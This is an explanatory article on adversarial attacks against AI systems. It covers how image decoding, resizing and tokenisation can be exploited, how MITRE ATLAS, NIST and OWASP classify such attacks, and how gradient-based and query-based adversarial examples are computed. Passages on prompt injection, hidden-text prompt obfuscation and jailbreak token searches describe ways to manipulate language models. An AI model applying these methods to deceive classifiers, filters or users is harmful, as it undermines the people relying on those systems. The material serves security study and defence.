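# Adversarial data crafting in application pipelines and attacks on model weights

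## What happens to an input before the model sees it

Adversarial data crafting means preparing an image, text or document so that an AI system produces an output its operator did not want. The best-known result is the classical adversarial example, an input with a small change tailored to what a model has learned so that the model makes a mistake. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this technique as "Craft Adversarial Data".

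A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) pointed out in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that researchers have mostly tested attacks on the model alone, although in practice a model is one component of a larger system. The software around it, the application pipeline, includes image decoders and resizers, document parsers, tokenisers for text, and tools that fetch further data. Preprocessing turns a file or text into the numbers the model receives. An attacker who understands the preprocessing steps can sometimes exploit them without knowing anything about the model.

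### From photograph to prediction

Suppose a user uploads a 1024-by-1024-pixel JPEG photograph to a service that runs ResNet-50. This widely used classifier sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" and "great white shark".

A JPEG file stores brightness separately from colour, in compressed form. A decoder rebuilds the pixels with the inverse discrete cosine transform and converts them to red, green and blue values. The JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) notes. According to *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of such differences, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce different pixel values from the same file, partly because some libraries use a faster, lower-quality version of the transform. Colour conversion adds further differences. Some hardware decoders output a format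 that uses only 12 bits per pixel, and converting that format to red, green and blue does not give exactly the same picture as decoding directly to those values.

Next the picture has to shrink, because ResNet-50 normally takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels. For the model's original set of weights, the *resnet50* page in the documentation of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, specifies resizing to 256 pixels and then cutting out the central 224 by 224. For this photograph, each pixel of the resized picture stands for a block of 16 pixels in the original. The simplest resizing method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, copies one of the 16 and drops the rest. Bilinear interpolation, in its basic form, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels and ignores the other 12. Image-scaling attacks depend on most of the original pixels having no influence on the result. The crop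 then removes a border 16 pixels wide, about 23% of the resized picture, so the model never receives the edges that a person sees in the photograph.

The last step before the model is normalisation. The software divides each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by 255, then subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For the red channel, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so a red value of 255 becomes about 2.25 and a value of 0 becomes about −2.12. The input to ResNet-50 is a block of 150,528 such numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). The model combines them with its 25,557,032 weights and produces a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

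PyTorch warns its users that there is no standard way to preprocess an image for a pretrained model. For its second, more accurate set of ResNet-50 weights, the recipe is to resize images to 232 pixels instead of 256, so that the crop removes only about 7% of the picture. The right preprocessing therefore depends on the weights, and a mismatch lowers accuracy even without an attack. *SysNoise* measured this loss on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.39% of the pictures correctly lost 0.98 percentage points on average when the decoder was changed, and up to 1.69 points when the resizing method was changed. In another test, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures resized with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.6% with that method and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. These figures are averages over ordinary photographs, whereas an attacker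 can construct a file to make two methods disagree as much as possible.

### From sentence to tokens

A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes, and different sequences can look the same on a screen. The letter "é", for example, can be stored as a single character or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the international character standard, advises that programs treat such equivalent strings as equal. Programs usually do this by normalising the text. Two of the four Unicode normalisation forms, NFC and NFD, give equivalent strings the same binary representation. The other two, NFKC and NFKD, also remove what the standard calls compatibility distinctions, such as the one between the single-character ligature "ﬁ" and the two letters "f" and "i".

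Then, or as part of the same process, a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The *Tokenizer* page from Hugging Face, which publishes widely used language-model software, describes four steps: normalise the raw text, split it into word-like units, break those into subword tokens with numeric IDs, and add any special markers the model uses.

Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows how text is prepared for a version of BERT, an early language model, that ignores capital letters. The normaliser turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". The tokeniser then splits this at spaces and punctuation into "hello", "how", "are", "u" and "?", and looks up their IDs. The model receives only the IDs, not the letters. In another Hugging Face example, a version of BERT that keeps capitals receives "Using a Transformer network is simple" as nine integers, beginning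 101, 7993, 170. Two mark the start and end of the sequence, and the other seven represent six words because the tokeniser splits "Transformer" in two.

Other models process the same text differently. Given "Hello, how are  you?" with a double space before "you", BERT's tokeniser drops the extra space, while the tokeniser for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 keeps it as a separate piece. The tokeniser for Google's T5 also drops the extra space but leaves the comma attached to "Hello". Normalisation is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Components*. A character that one system converts to a plain letter may therefore reach another system's model in a different form.

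### Notation and points of attack

A short notation covers both journeys. Let x be the source file, meaning the image, text or document as the user submits it and as a person would view it. Let p be the preprocessing, f the model and θ (theta) its weights. The model input is p(x), and the output of the whole system is

f_θ(p(x)).

For the photograph, x is the JPEG, p(x) is the block of 150,528 numbers, and θ is the list of about 25.6 million weights.

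Most preprocessing steps map many different source files to the same model input, as Sitawarin and colleagues stress. Two photographs that differ only well inside the discarded border give the same p(x), and so do "Hello" and "hello" under a tokeniser that lowercases. Yet other changes to x that are hardly visible to a person have a very large effect on p(x).

An attacker can work on three things in this expression.

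- **The behaviour of p.** The attacker looks for a source file that preprocessing turns into a model input with different content. This is a pipeline attack.
- **The behaviour of f_θ, with θ fixed.** The attacker looks for a model input on which the learned function gives a wrong answer. Classical adversarial examples are of this kind.
- **θ itself.** The attacker changes the stored or loaded weights, for instance by flipping bits in memory, which is weight tampering. Poisoned training data can also lead to different weights, by a longer route.

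People use the phrase "attack on the weights" for both classical adversarial examples and weight tampering, which causes a good deal of confusion. In a classical adversarial example, the attacker uses the weights, or an approximation of them, to work out which small change to the input will push the output in the wrong direction, then submits the changed input without altering the weights. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) made the same distinction in *SoK*, an early survey of machine-learning security, where they wrote that an attacker at inference time, when a trained model is in use, may have access to the model's internals but does not modify them.

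A successful adversarial example leaves every byte of the model's weight file (97.8 MB for ResNet-50) unchanged, so the next user who submits an ordinary photograph gets the prediction they would have got anyway. If an attacker alters the file, later users may get different predictions even for inputs that nobody has tampered with. The distinction is less clear in systems that keep learning from what users submit, because crafted inputs can slowly change the model, as Papernot and colleagues observe.

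### Model error and content mismatch

With θ fixed, an attack on p and an attack on f_θ can look identical from outside. In either case, a user might submit what is plainly a picture of a sheep and get the answer "wolf". To distinguish the two attacks, one has to look at p(x), the input the model receives.

In a model error, the person and the model receive the same content and the model gets it wrong. If an engineer turned the saved model input back into a picture, a person would still see a sheep. In a content mismatch, a person would see a wolf in that picture, so the model has classified its input correctly, but that input is not what the user saw. Sitawarin and colleagues make this point about image-scaling attacks, noting that any accurate classifier will give the full-size and reduced pictures different labels, and both labels will be right. For text, the corresponding check is to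 convert the token IDs back into characters and compare the result with what was on the screen. This check is less exact because some tokenisers discard information, such as repeated spaces, so the original can't always be fully recovered.

Adversarial training, a common remedy for model errors, trains a model on adversarial examples so that its weights resist them. This does not help if preprocessing has already changed what the input shows. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, argue that scaling attacks would succeed even against networks that were robust to adversarial examples. *SysNoise* provides similar evidence, though it measured accidental differences between systems, not attacks. Adversarially trained models lost significantly more accuracy than ordinary ones on 80% of the types of system difference tested.

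Some attacks involve both the preprocessing p and the model f_θ. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a single attack that exploits weaknesses in the resizer and the model together. An attacker can also use p to influence the weights θ. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) hid a backdoor trigger in training images so that it appeared only after downscaling. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a manipulated model behave as the attacker chose. For such combined attacks, it is useful to distinguish the part of the result that comes from p from the part that comes from f_θ.

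### Crafted files and compromised software

A content mismatch can arise in two ways. In the first, the attacker controls only the file, and the software that transforms it works as its developers intended. The output is f_θ(p(x′)), where x′ is the crafted file. In the second, the file is ordinary, but the attacker controls some of the software, such as a compromised image library or a tool that alters documents before passing them on. The output is then f_θ(p′(x)), where p′ is the altered preprocessing.

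The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the capabilities that these attacks require. "Testing data control" is the ability to alter a deployed model's inputs, "source code control" is the ability to modify code, including third-party libraries, and "model control" is the ability to change the weights. These correspond roughly to changing x, p and θ, respectively.

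A classical adversarial example also has the form f_θ(p(x′)). As in an image-scaling attack, the attacker submits a crafted file to unmodified software and needs to control only that file. The two attacks differ only in where the failure occurs, so a classification based on the attacker's actions will tend to group them together.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model's internals, including its architecture and weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. White-box access does not imply the ability to change the model. For example, anyone can download PyTorch's weights for ResNet-50 and study them. If a company runs the same weights on its own server, that person has white-box knowledge of the company's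 model, but this knowledge does not let them change the server's copy.

These terms usually describe what an attacker knows about f_θ, which can be quite different from what the attacker knows about p. *SysNoise* tested 11 resizing methods from two libraries. An outsider could try all 11 in an afternoon but could not feasibly guess 25.6 million weights. According to Quiring and colleagues, an attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the target size to carry out an image-scaling attack. An attacker with only black-box access to a model can therefore still know its preprocessing completely.

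Knowing p also helps an attacker whose real target is f_θ. Sitawarin and colleagues ran a standard black-box attack, which searches for an adversarial example by sending many slightly different queries. The attack succeeded against a bare classifier with an average distortion, a measure of how much it had to change the picture, of 3.7. The average rose to 28.5 when a step such as resizing or compression was placed in front of the same classifier, because the attack used many of its queries on changes that preprocessing then erased. The researchers then identified the preprocessing first, which often took only a few hundred queries, and adapted the search to it. This made the attack about as strong as it had been against the classifier alone.

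## What MITRE ATLAS means by "Craft Adversarial Data"

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains both ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) and ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks whose format ATLAS follows. As of early October 2026, the latest version of *ATLAS* (2020) appears to be 2026.07, from July.

The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an operation, such as gaining access or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. There are 16 tactics, from Reconnaissance to Impact. "Craft Adversarial Data" (AML.T0043, or T0043 for short) is a technique in the 13th tactic, AI Attack Staging.

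In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack on the target model, tailoring it using knowledge of the target system and any access they have to it. The tactic also includes training a substitute model and poisoning the target model. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. T0043 therefore covers making the crafted input, and the effects of submitting it fall under other entries.

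### The definition and the five sub-techniques

MITRE defines adversarial data as "inputs to an AI model that have been modified" to cause the effect the attacker wants in the target model, such as a wrong classification, a missed detection or very high energy consumption. Attackers typically limit the size or location of the change so that a person won't notice it, but MITRE adds that concealment may not matter for every purpose. Its example of adversarial data is an image that the model misclassifies but a person would still recognise.

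ATLAS defines the technique much more broadly than its sub-techniques. The definition includes visible changes, inputs that waste electricity without causing the model to make a mistake, and changes made without using the model's weights.

White-Box Optimization, Black-Box Optimization and Black-Box Transfer differ in how much access to the target model the attacker needs. In White-Box Optimization, the attacker has full access to the model and optimises the input against it directly. MITRE rates the resulting inputs as the most effective against that model. In Black-Box Optimization, the attacker can only query the model, usually through an API that the victim may be monitoring. This takes more queries and generally works less well. In Black-Box Transfer, the attacker optimises an input against one or more substitute models and relies on it working against the target too, which is likely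 if the substitutes are similar enough.

In Manual Modification, the attacker changes parts of the data that they suspect the model relies on, without using an optimisation algorithm. They may continue by trial and error until a change works. In the fifth sub-technique, Insert Backdoor Trigger, the attacker adds a pattern to the input to activate the backdoor in an already poisoned model.

ATLAS also grades the maturity of each entry. Of the five sub-techniques, only Manual Modification is graded "Realized", the highest of three grades, and the other four are graded "Demonstrated". If the grades are a fair guide, attackers outside the laboratory have used manual changes more than the optimisation methods that dominate the research literature.

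None of the five sub-techniques mentions preprocessing, and an image-scaling attack fits none of them well. The attacker solves an optimisation problem, but it concerns the resizing software. They may know that software completely and have no access to the model, so neither "white-box" nor "black-box" applies in MITRE's sense. Manual Modification comes closer for text, where an attacker might replace a letter with a look-alike by hand, but MITRE describes it as guesswork about what helps the model do its task. The safest classification for an image-scaling attack is T0043 itself, with no sub-technique. MITRE's wording permits this because it introduces the list of methods with "such as".

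Preprocessing does appear elsewhere in the catalogue. Under Unsafe AI Artifacts, MITRE lists preprocessing logic and tokeniser metadata among the parts of a model package that an attacker might manipulate. Modify Prompt Construction Logic, an entry added in July 2026, includes tokeniser settings. In both entries the attacker alters the software, turning p into p′, whereas an image-scaling attack leaves p unchanged.

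### Two readings of "input"

The definition does not make clear whether an "input" to a model is the source file x or the model input p(x). The choice makes little difference for a classical adversarial example, where the attacker changes a photograph slightly, the change survives preprocessing, and a person would see the same content before and after. But for attacks that involve the pipeline, it determines which ones meet the definition.

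Suppose first that "input" means the source file. An image-scaling attack meets every part of the definition: the attacker modifies a photograph of a sheep, a person still sees a sheep, and the system labels it "wolf". A sentence with look-alike characters also qualifies. But if compromised software, such as a tampered image library, turns an ordinary photograph of a sheep into a picture of a wolf, the photograph is not adversarial data, because nobody has modified the source file.

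If "input" means the model input, the results are nearly reversed. The tampered library now qualifies, because the attacker has modified what the model receives. The image-scaling attack fits awkwardly, because the model input is a picture of a wolf and the model labels it correctly. One could still call that picture "modified", since the original photograph would have been reduced to a picture of a sheep, and it has the effect the attacker wanted. But it is quite unlike MITRE's example, because a person who looked at the model input would also answer "wolf".

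| Case | "Input" means the source file | "Input" means the model input |
|---|---|---|
| Classical adversarial example | Included | Included |
| Image-scaling attack on unmodified software | Included | Doubtful, because the model labels its input correctly |
| Ordinary file, compromised preprocessing | Excluded | Included |
| Ordinary file, altered weights | Excluded | Excluded |

The catalogue has evidence for both readings. The definition refers to how a person perceives the data, which favours the source file, because people look at photographs rather than blocks of 150,528 normalised numbers. Another entry, Physical Environment Access, describes attackers who influence a model by interfering with data where a system collects it, a step earlier than the source file. MITRE therefore does not limit attacks to the numbers that reach the network.

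MITRE's wording in T0043 supports the reading that adversarial data means input to the model. The entry refers to the "AI model" and "target model" throughout, while other entries, such as the one on flooding a system with junk data, use "AI system". It also distinguishes most of the sub-techniques by the attacker's access to the model. An older copy of the catalogue already had essentially the same definition and the same five sub-techniques, with "machine learning model" in place of "AI model".

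D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures, has a page for *Craft Adversarial Data* (T0043), but the page repeats the definition and does not yet list any digital artifacts that the attack involves. Such a list could help settle the question. If it named an image file, for instance, the source-file reading would be the obvious one.

On balance, the source-file reading fits the wording better. Under that reading, T0043 covers pipeline attacks that use a crafted file, while compromised software falls under other entries. However, MITRE probably did not have pipeline attacks in mind, because the adversarial image example and the three optimisation methods all concern a model that makes errors on its own input.

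### Crafting an input and evading a model

Evade AI Model, T0015, is the entry most easily confused with T0043. It covers preventing a model from correctly identifying what some data contains, for instance to get malware past an AI-based virus scanner. An attacker can do this by crafting adversarial data or by using a deepfake, which is synthetic media that fools a model expecting authentic data, such as one used for face-recognition login. The corresponding D3FEND page, MITRE's *Evade AI Model*, has the same definition and also has no artifacts.

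Preparing adversarial data is T0043, and using it to evade a model is T0015. An attacker who prepares an image to get past a content filter but never uploads it has carried out only T0043. Crafted data can also serve other purposes, and MITRE names Erode AI Model Integrity, in which the attacker degrades a model's performance so that its owner gradually loses confidence in it. An attacker can evade a model without any adversarial data in the sense of T0043, for example by using a deepfake.

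Between crafting and use, the attacker may test the input, which MITRE lists as Verify Attack. MITRE assumes that the attacker can query the model through an API or has an offline copy. It warns that such tests can be hard to detect because they need so few queries. Much of the testing for an image-scaling attack needs no model, because the attacker can run the same resizing software on their own computer and look at the result. This leaves the victim no queries to detect. If the small picture clearly shows a wolf, any competent classifier will probably label it as one.

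The definition of evasion is ambiguous in the same way as the definition of adversarial data. In the sheep-and-wolf case, the model correctly identifies the contents of its input but not those of the source file. This is still evasion to a victim such as the operator of a content filter, who cares about the file that users will see.

### Different entries for language models

The July 2026 catalogue labels each technique with the platforms it applies to: Predictive AI (models such as classifiers and detectors), Generative AI (models that produce text or images), Agentic AI (models that act through tools) and Enterprise (conventional computer systems). T0043, all five of its sub-techniques and Evade AI Model have only the Predictive AI label. In the older copy, every entry had the platform "ATLAS", so the labels did not restrict crafted data to predictive models.

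For large language models (LLMs), the nearest equivalents are three entries marked Generative AI and Agentic AI.

LLM Prompt Injection, T0051, covers malicious prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions and following the attacker's. The injection is direct if the attacker is the one using the model. It is indirect if the model picks up the prompt from another source during its normal work, such as text or multimedia from a website. A third form, which MITRE lists for agents only, stays inactive until a user's action or some event triggers it. MITRE places prompt injection under the Execution tactic, but the older copy of the catalogue listed it under Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion instead.

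LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) is the preparatory step, in which the attacker uses what they have learned about a generative system to write a prompt that gets past its defences. They may revise the prompt until it works consistently. T0065 corresponds closely to T0043 but falls under a different tactic, Resource Development.

LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068), listed under Defense Evasion, covers hiding a prompt injection from people, a model's guardrails or other detection tools. For text, MITRE's examples include very small type, text in the same colour as the background and hidden HTML elements. For other media, the attacker might hide instructions in an image's pixels or a file's metadata. The technique also includes encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that looks unreadable.

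Of the entries discussed here, T0068 comes closest to describing a pipeline attack. White text on a white page works because the document parser extracts the characters and discards their colour, so the model receives words that a person did not see. The entry also covers base64 text, which preprocessing passes on unchanged and the model itself decodes. The model input then contains the same unreadable string as the source file, so there is no content mismatch. MITRE groups the two techniques because both conceal something, although white text depends on the preprocessing p and base64 depends on the model f_θ.

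ATLAS classifies image-scaling attacks differently depending on the kind of model that receives the resized image. An attacker could use the same resizing weakness to hide a picture of a wolf from the people who check images for a classifier, or to hide a written instruction from a chatbot's user. The first attack falls under T0043 and T0015, and the second under T0065, T0068 and T0051. The two attacks share none of these five entries, even though the software flaw and the mathematics may be identical.

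MITRE divides classical adversarial methods in the same way. Some attackers use an algorithm to find a string of tokens, often nonsensical to a reader, that bypasses a language model's safety rules. MITRE notes that attackers can do this with full access to the weights or with queries alone, which makes the method very similar to White-Box and Black-Box Optimization. But ATLAS lists it under LLM Jailbreak, with the generative and agentic labels.

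The platform labels do not completely separate the two kinds of model. Erode AI Model Integrity, which depends on "adversarial data inputs", applies to predictive, generative and agentic systems. The entry on resource-intensive queries also applies to all three, and in it MITRE mentions "sponge examples" that waste energy in both vision and language models. Wasting energy is also one of the effects in the definition of T0043. The labels help analysts decide where to file a case, but they are poor evidence that an attack works differently on the two kinds of model.

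### How NIST and OWASP sort the same attacks

Two other schemes are in common use, and neither has a separate category for preprocessing attacks. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, treats predictive and generative AI separately. Within each, it classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. For predictive models, the main classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. An image-scaling attack on a deployed classifier would count as evasion, like a classical adversarial example, because in both cases the attacker controls the input to a trained model. If the image hides an instruction to a language model, the attack counts as prompt injection.

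NIST's list of capabilities separates crafted files from compromised libraries and altered weights. But one capability, "testing data control", covers files crafted to exploit either the resizer or the network. To tell these apart, an analyst would also have to record which component the attacker knew about and what they knew about it.

OWASP, an open-source security community, takes a more practical approach and ranks ten risks to applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order. Prompt injection comes first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks and the poisoning of data or models. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings,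 and careless handling of the model's output. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the ten categories are the same as in 2025, but eight have changed position and one has a new name.

The ranking indicates which risks deserve attention first. For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Invicti (2026), puts the number at 7,714 and reports that the list was still based mainly on the community vote, although the incident data differed from it in places. A high position is therefore partly a judgement about priorities, and it does not indicate how an attack works technically.

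The ten categories are of different kinds. Prompt injection is an attack, misinformation is a result, and supply chain risk concerns a component's origin. A pipeline attack that delivers hidden instructions to a language model would fall under prompt injection, a compromised parser under supply chain, and tampered weights under data and model poisoning. An image-scaling attack on a standalone classifier falls outside the list, which covers only applications that use language models. "Hidden context exposure" concerns attackers who read back material that the application meant to keep from users, so it doesn't apply here.

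The OWASP list has a category for careless handling of a model's output but none for the software that prepares its input. An organisation that used only the ten headings as a checklist could test its chatbot thoroughly for typed prompt injections and never examine how the chatbot resizes uploaded images. It could follow OWASP's mappings to ATLAS, NIST's work and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, but neither T0043 in ATLAS nor NIST's evasion class would direct it to the resizer.

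### Questions for classifying a case

All three schemes group attacks with different mechanisms under one heading, so a category name alone is not enough to describe an incident. The answers to five questions provide most of the missing detail.

1. What did the attacker change: the source file, the preprocessing software or the weights? T0043, on the source-file reading, requires a modified file.
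2. Does the model input show a person the same content as the source file? If it does, a wrong answer is a model error. If not, the case is a content mismatch.
3. What did the attacker need to know or have access to? Knowledge of the resizer or tokeniser alone points to a pipeline attack. Use of the weights, of a substitute model or of many queries suggests an attack on the learned function.
4. What kind of model receives the input? For a predictive model, the ATLAS entry for the crafted data is T0043. For a generative or agentic one, the candidates are T0065, T0068 and T0051.
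5. What did the attacker achieve? Getting content past a classifier is T0015. Making a language model follow a planted instruction is T0051.

In the image-scaling attack that makes a classifier label a photograph of a sheep "wolf", the attacker changes the source file so that the model input shows different content. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the target size. The target is a predictive model and the effect is evasion, so the ATLAS entries are T0043 and T0015. A classical adversarial example made from the same photograph would receive the same two entries, even though its model input would still show a sheep and the attacker would have had to learn something about the model.

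## The classical adversarial example: small changes computed from the weights

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the field's best-known picture. The researchers started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern that looks like coloured noise, changing each input value by 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person can't tell the two pictures apart. It labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

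Far better classifiers have replaced GoogLeNet, but attackers still use the method behind the panda picture. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers modified the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and the change is too small to alter the 8-bit image. In the notation f_θ(p(x)), they changed p(x) directly, and saving the result as an ordinary image file would have erased the change. Someone attacking a deployed system instead has to find a file x′ whose alterations survive preprocessing.

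### Computing the change from the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues called their technique the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training software measures a model's error with a loss J, a number that rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. It then computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights, which shows how to adjust each weight to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead.

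Let z be the model input p(x) and y the correct label. The method has five steps.

1. Run the model on z and compute J(θ, z, y).
2. Compute the gradient ∇_z J by backpropagation, the procedure that training also uses. For each input value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by a small number ε (epsilon) and add them to z.
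5. Clip any value that has left the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, includes this step.

Before clipping, the result is

z′ = z + ε · sign(∇_z J(θ, z, y)).

The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size because the only limit is on how far any single value may move. Under that limit, moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its sign increases the loss the most, at least in a linear approximation. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the signs instead of adding them.

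A gradient describes the function accurately only close to z. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

z_{k+1} = Π(z_k + α · sign(∇_z J(θ, z_k, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Suppose ε is 8 and α is 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. A pixel that starts at 100 and rises at every step reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. FGSM amounts to a single step of this procedure, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains for the version with a target label.

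### Why a tiny change is enough

A linear model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 input values by its own weight, either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds the products to get a score. The attacker may change each input value by only 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and together they raise it by 1.0. With the opposite signs, the score falls by 1.0. In a model that turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability from 62% to 38% and reverses the decision.

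Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for n weights with an average size of m, the matched change moves the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single value changes more. With ResNet-50's 150,528 inputs and the same weight sizes, the score would move by about 150.

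For a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM gives the most damaging change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far larger than in the panda picture, but people can still read digits altered by that much. They argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier writers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Their evidence was how well FGSM worked, even though it is a linear method that needs little computation. The linear account is only an approximation for deep networks, which is why recomputing the gradient in PGD helps.

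The example also shows why the attack depends on θ, since the best change to each input is ε times the sign of its weight. Suppose the attacker tries the same change on a second model whose weights have the same size but different signs. If half the signs agree, the contributions cancel and the score does not move. If three quarters agree, the score moves by 0.5, which may still be enough for the attack to work.

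### Transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker used to make it. Models trained for similar tasks often learn similar functions, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead others in the same way. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reports that examples optimised against several models at once sometimes look more meaningful to people, so these changes may rely on features that many models, and perhaps people, use to recognise things.

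Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for this similarity in multimodal models, which take both images and text. They ran 1,000 captioned pictures through open CLIP models, which match images with descriptions, and through two openly available chatbots, then compared how the models arranged the pictures in their internal representations. The arrangements were often most alike some layers before the end, whereas most earlier attacks had used only the final layer. Their attack therefore pushes an image towards a target picture and its captions across several late layers of several CLIP models at once. It also rewards consistency across models and altered views of the image, which discourages changes that exploit the quirks of a single model.

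### Replacing the gradient with queries

If a service returns confidence scores, an attacker who can't see the weights and has no suitable substitute model can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack for services that return only a label. The attack starts with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then reduces the alteration step by step while checking that the answer stays wrong. The paper also applied the attack to two commercial models from Clarifai.

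HopSkipJump, a later method, estimates the gradient's direction from labels alone. Near the boundary between two answers, the attacker adds many small random patterns to the image and submits each version. A pattern counts as +1 if it leads to the wrong answer and −1 if it doesn't. The average of the patterns, weighted by these values, points approximately along the gradient. The attacker follows that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats.

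Commercial services have been targets from early on. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) lists attacks by Papernot and colleagues on prediction services from Amazon and Google, and one by Ilyas and colleagues on Google Cloud Vision. But counting queries can understate how hard an attack is to carry out. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* points out that a content filter may suspend an account after too many prohibited uploads, and that existing label-only attacks submit a great many images that the filter flags as prohibited.

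### What preprocessing does to the change

Researchers have often tested transferred examples by feeding them straight into the victim model. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) restored each victim's normal resizing and cropping, and the attacks became less effective. Attackers can compensate by applying transformations like those of the pipeline while computing the change. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025), this made several attacks transfer better, with about the same amount of visible noise. OpenAI describes adversarial pictures that worked even after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, including one of a washer that a classifier labelled "safe".

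Sitawarin and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how much ignoring preprocessing weakens an attack. They attacked a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet, behind one or more preprocessing steps. The attacker could submit any image but saw only the resulting label. The researchers tuned each attack's settings separately for each preprocessor, so poor tuning does not explain the differences. They measured distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The table gives the average distortion for HopSkipJump when any wrong label counts as success.

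| Preprocessing before the model | Distortion if the attack ignores it | Distortion if the attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduce colour values to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
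| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The difference in image size explains almost all of the result for nearest-neighbour resizing. The resizer keeps about 4.8% of the pixels, but an attack that ignores it alters all of them. Spreading a change evenly over a picture 1,024 pixels wide rather than 224 multiplies this measure by 1,024/224, or about 4.6, and 3.6 × 4.6 is about 16.5. The change to a typical pixel is therefore no stronger than before, and a person might not find the picture much more distorted. With bilinear resizing, which also blends neighbouring pixels, the typical change is about 50% stronger.

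For cropping and resizing, the improved attack first shrinks the picture to the size the model expects, then submits it. The victim's resizer leaves a picture of that size unchanged, so the attacker can search directly among model inputs. After finding a small adversarial picture, the attacker computes a full-size picture that shrinks to exactly that result and is as close to the original as possible. Image-scaling attacks solve a similar problem, but their small picture shows something entirely different from the full-size one.

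For compression and colour reduction, the researchers biased the search towards changes that survive preprocessing. The distortion was smaller than for the classifier without preprocessing, probably because a slight change to the file can make a value round to the next level, which enlarges the change.

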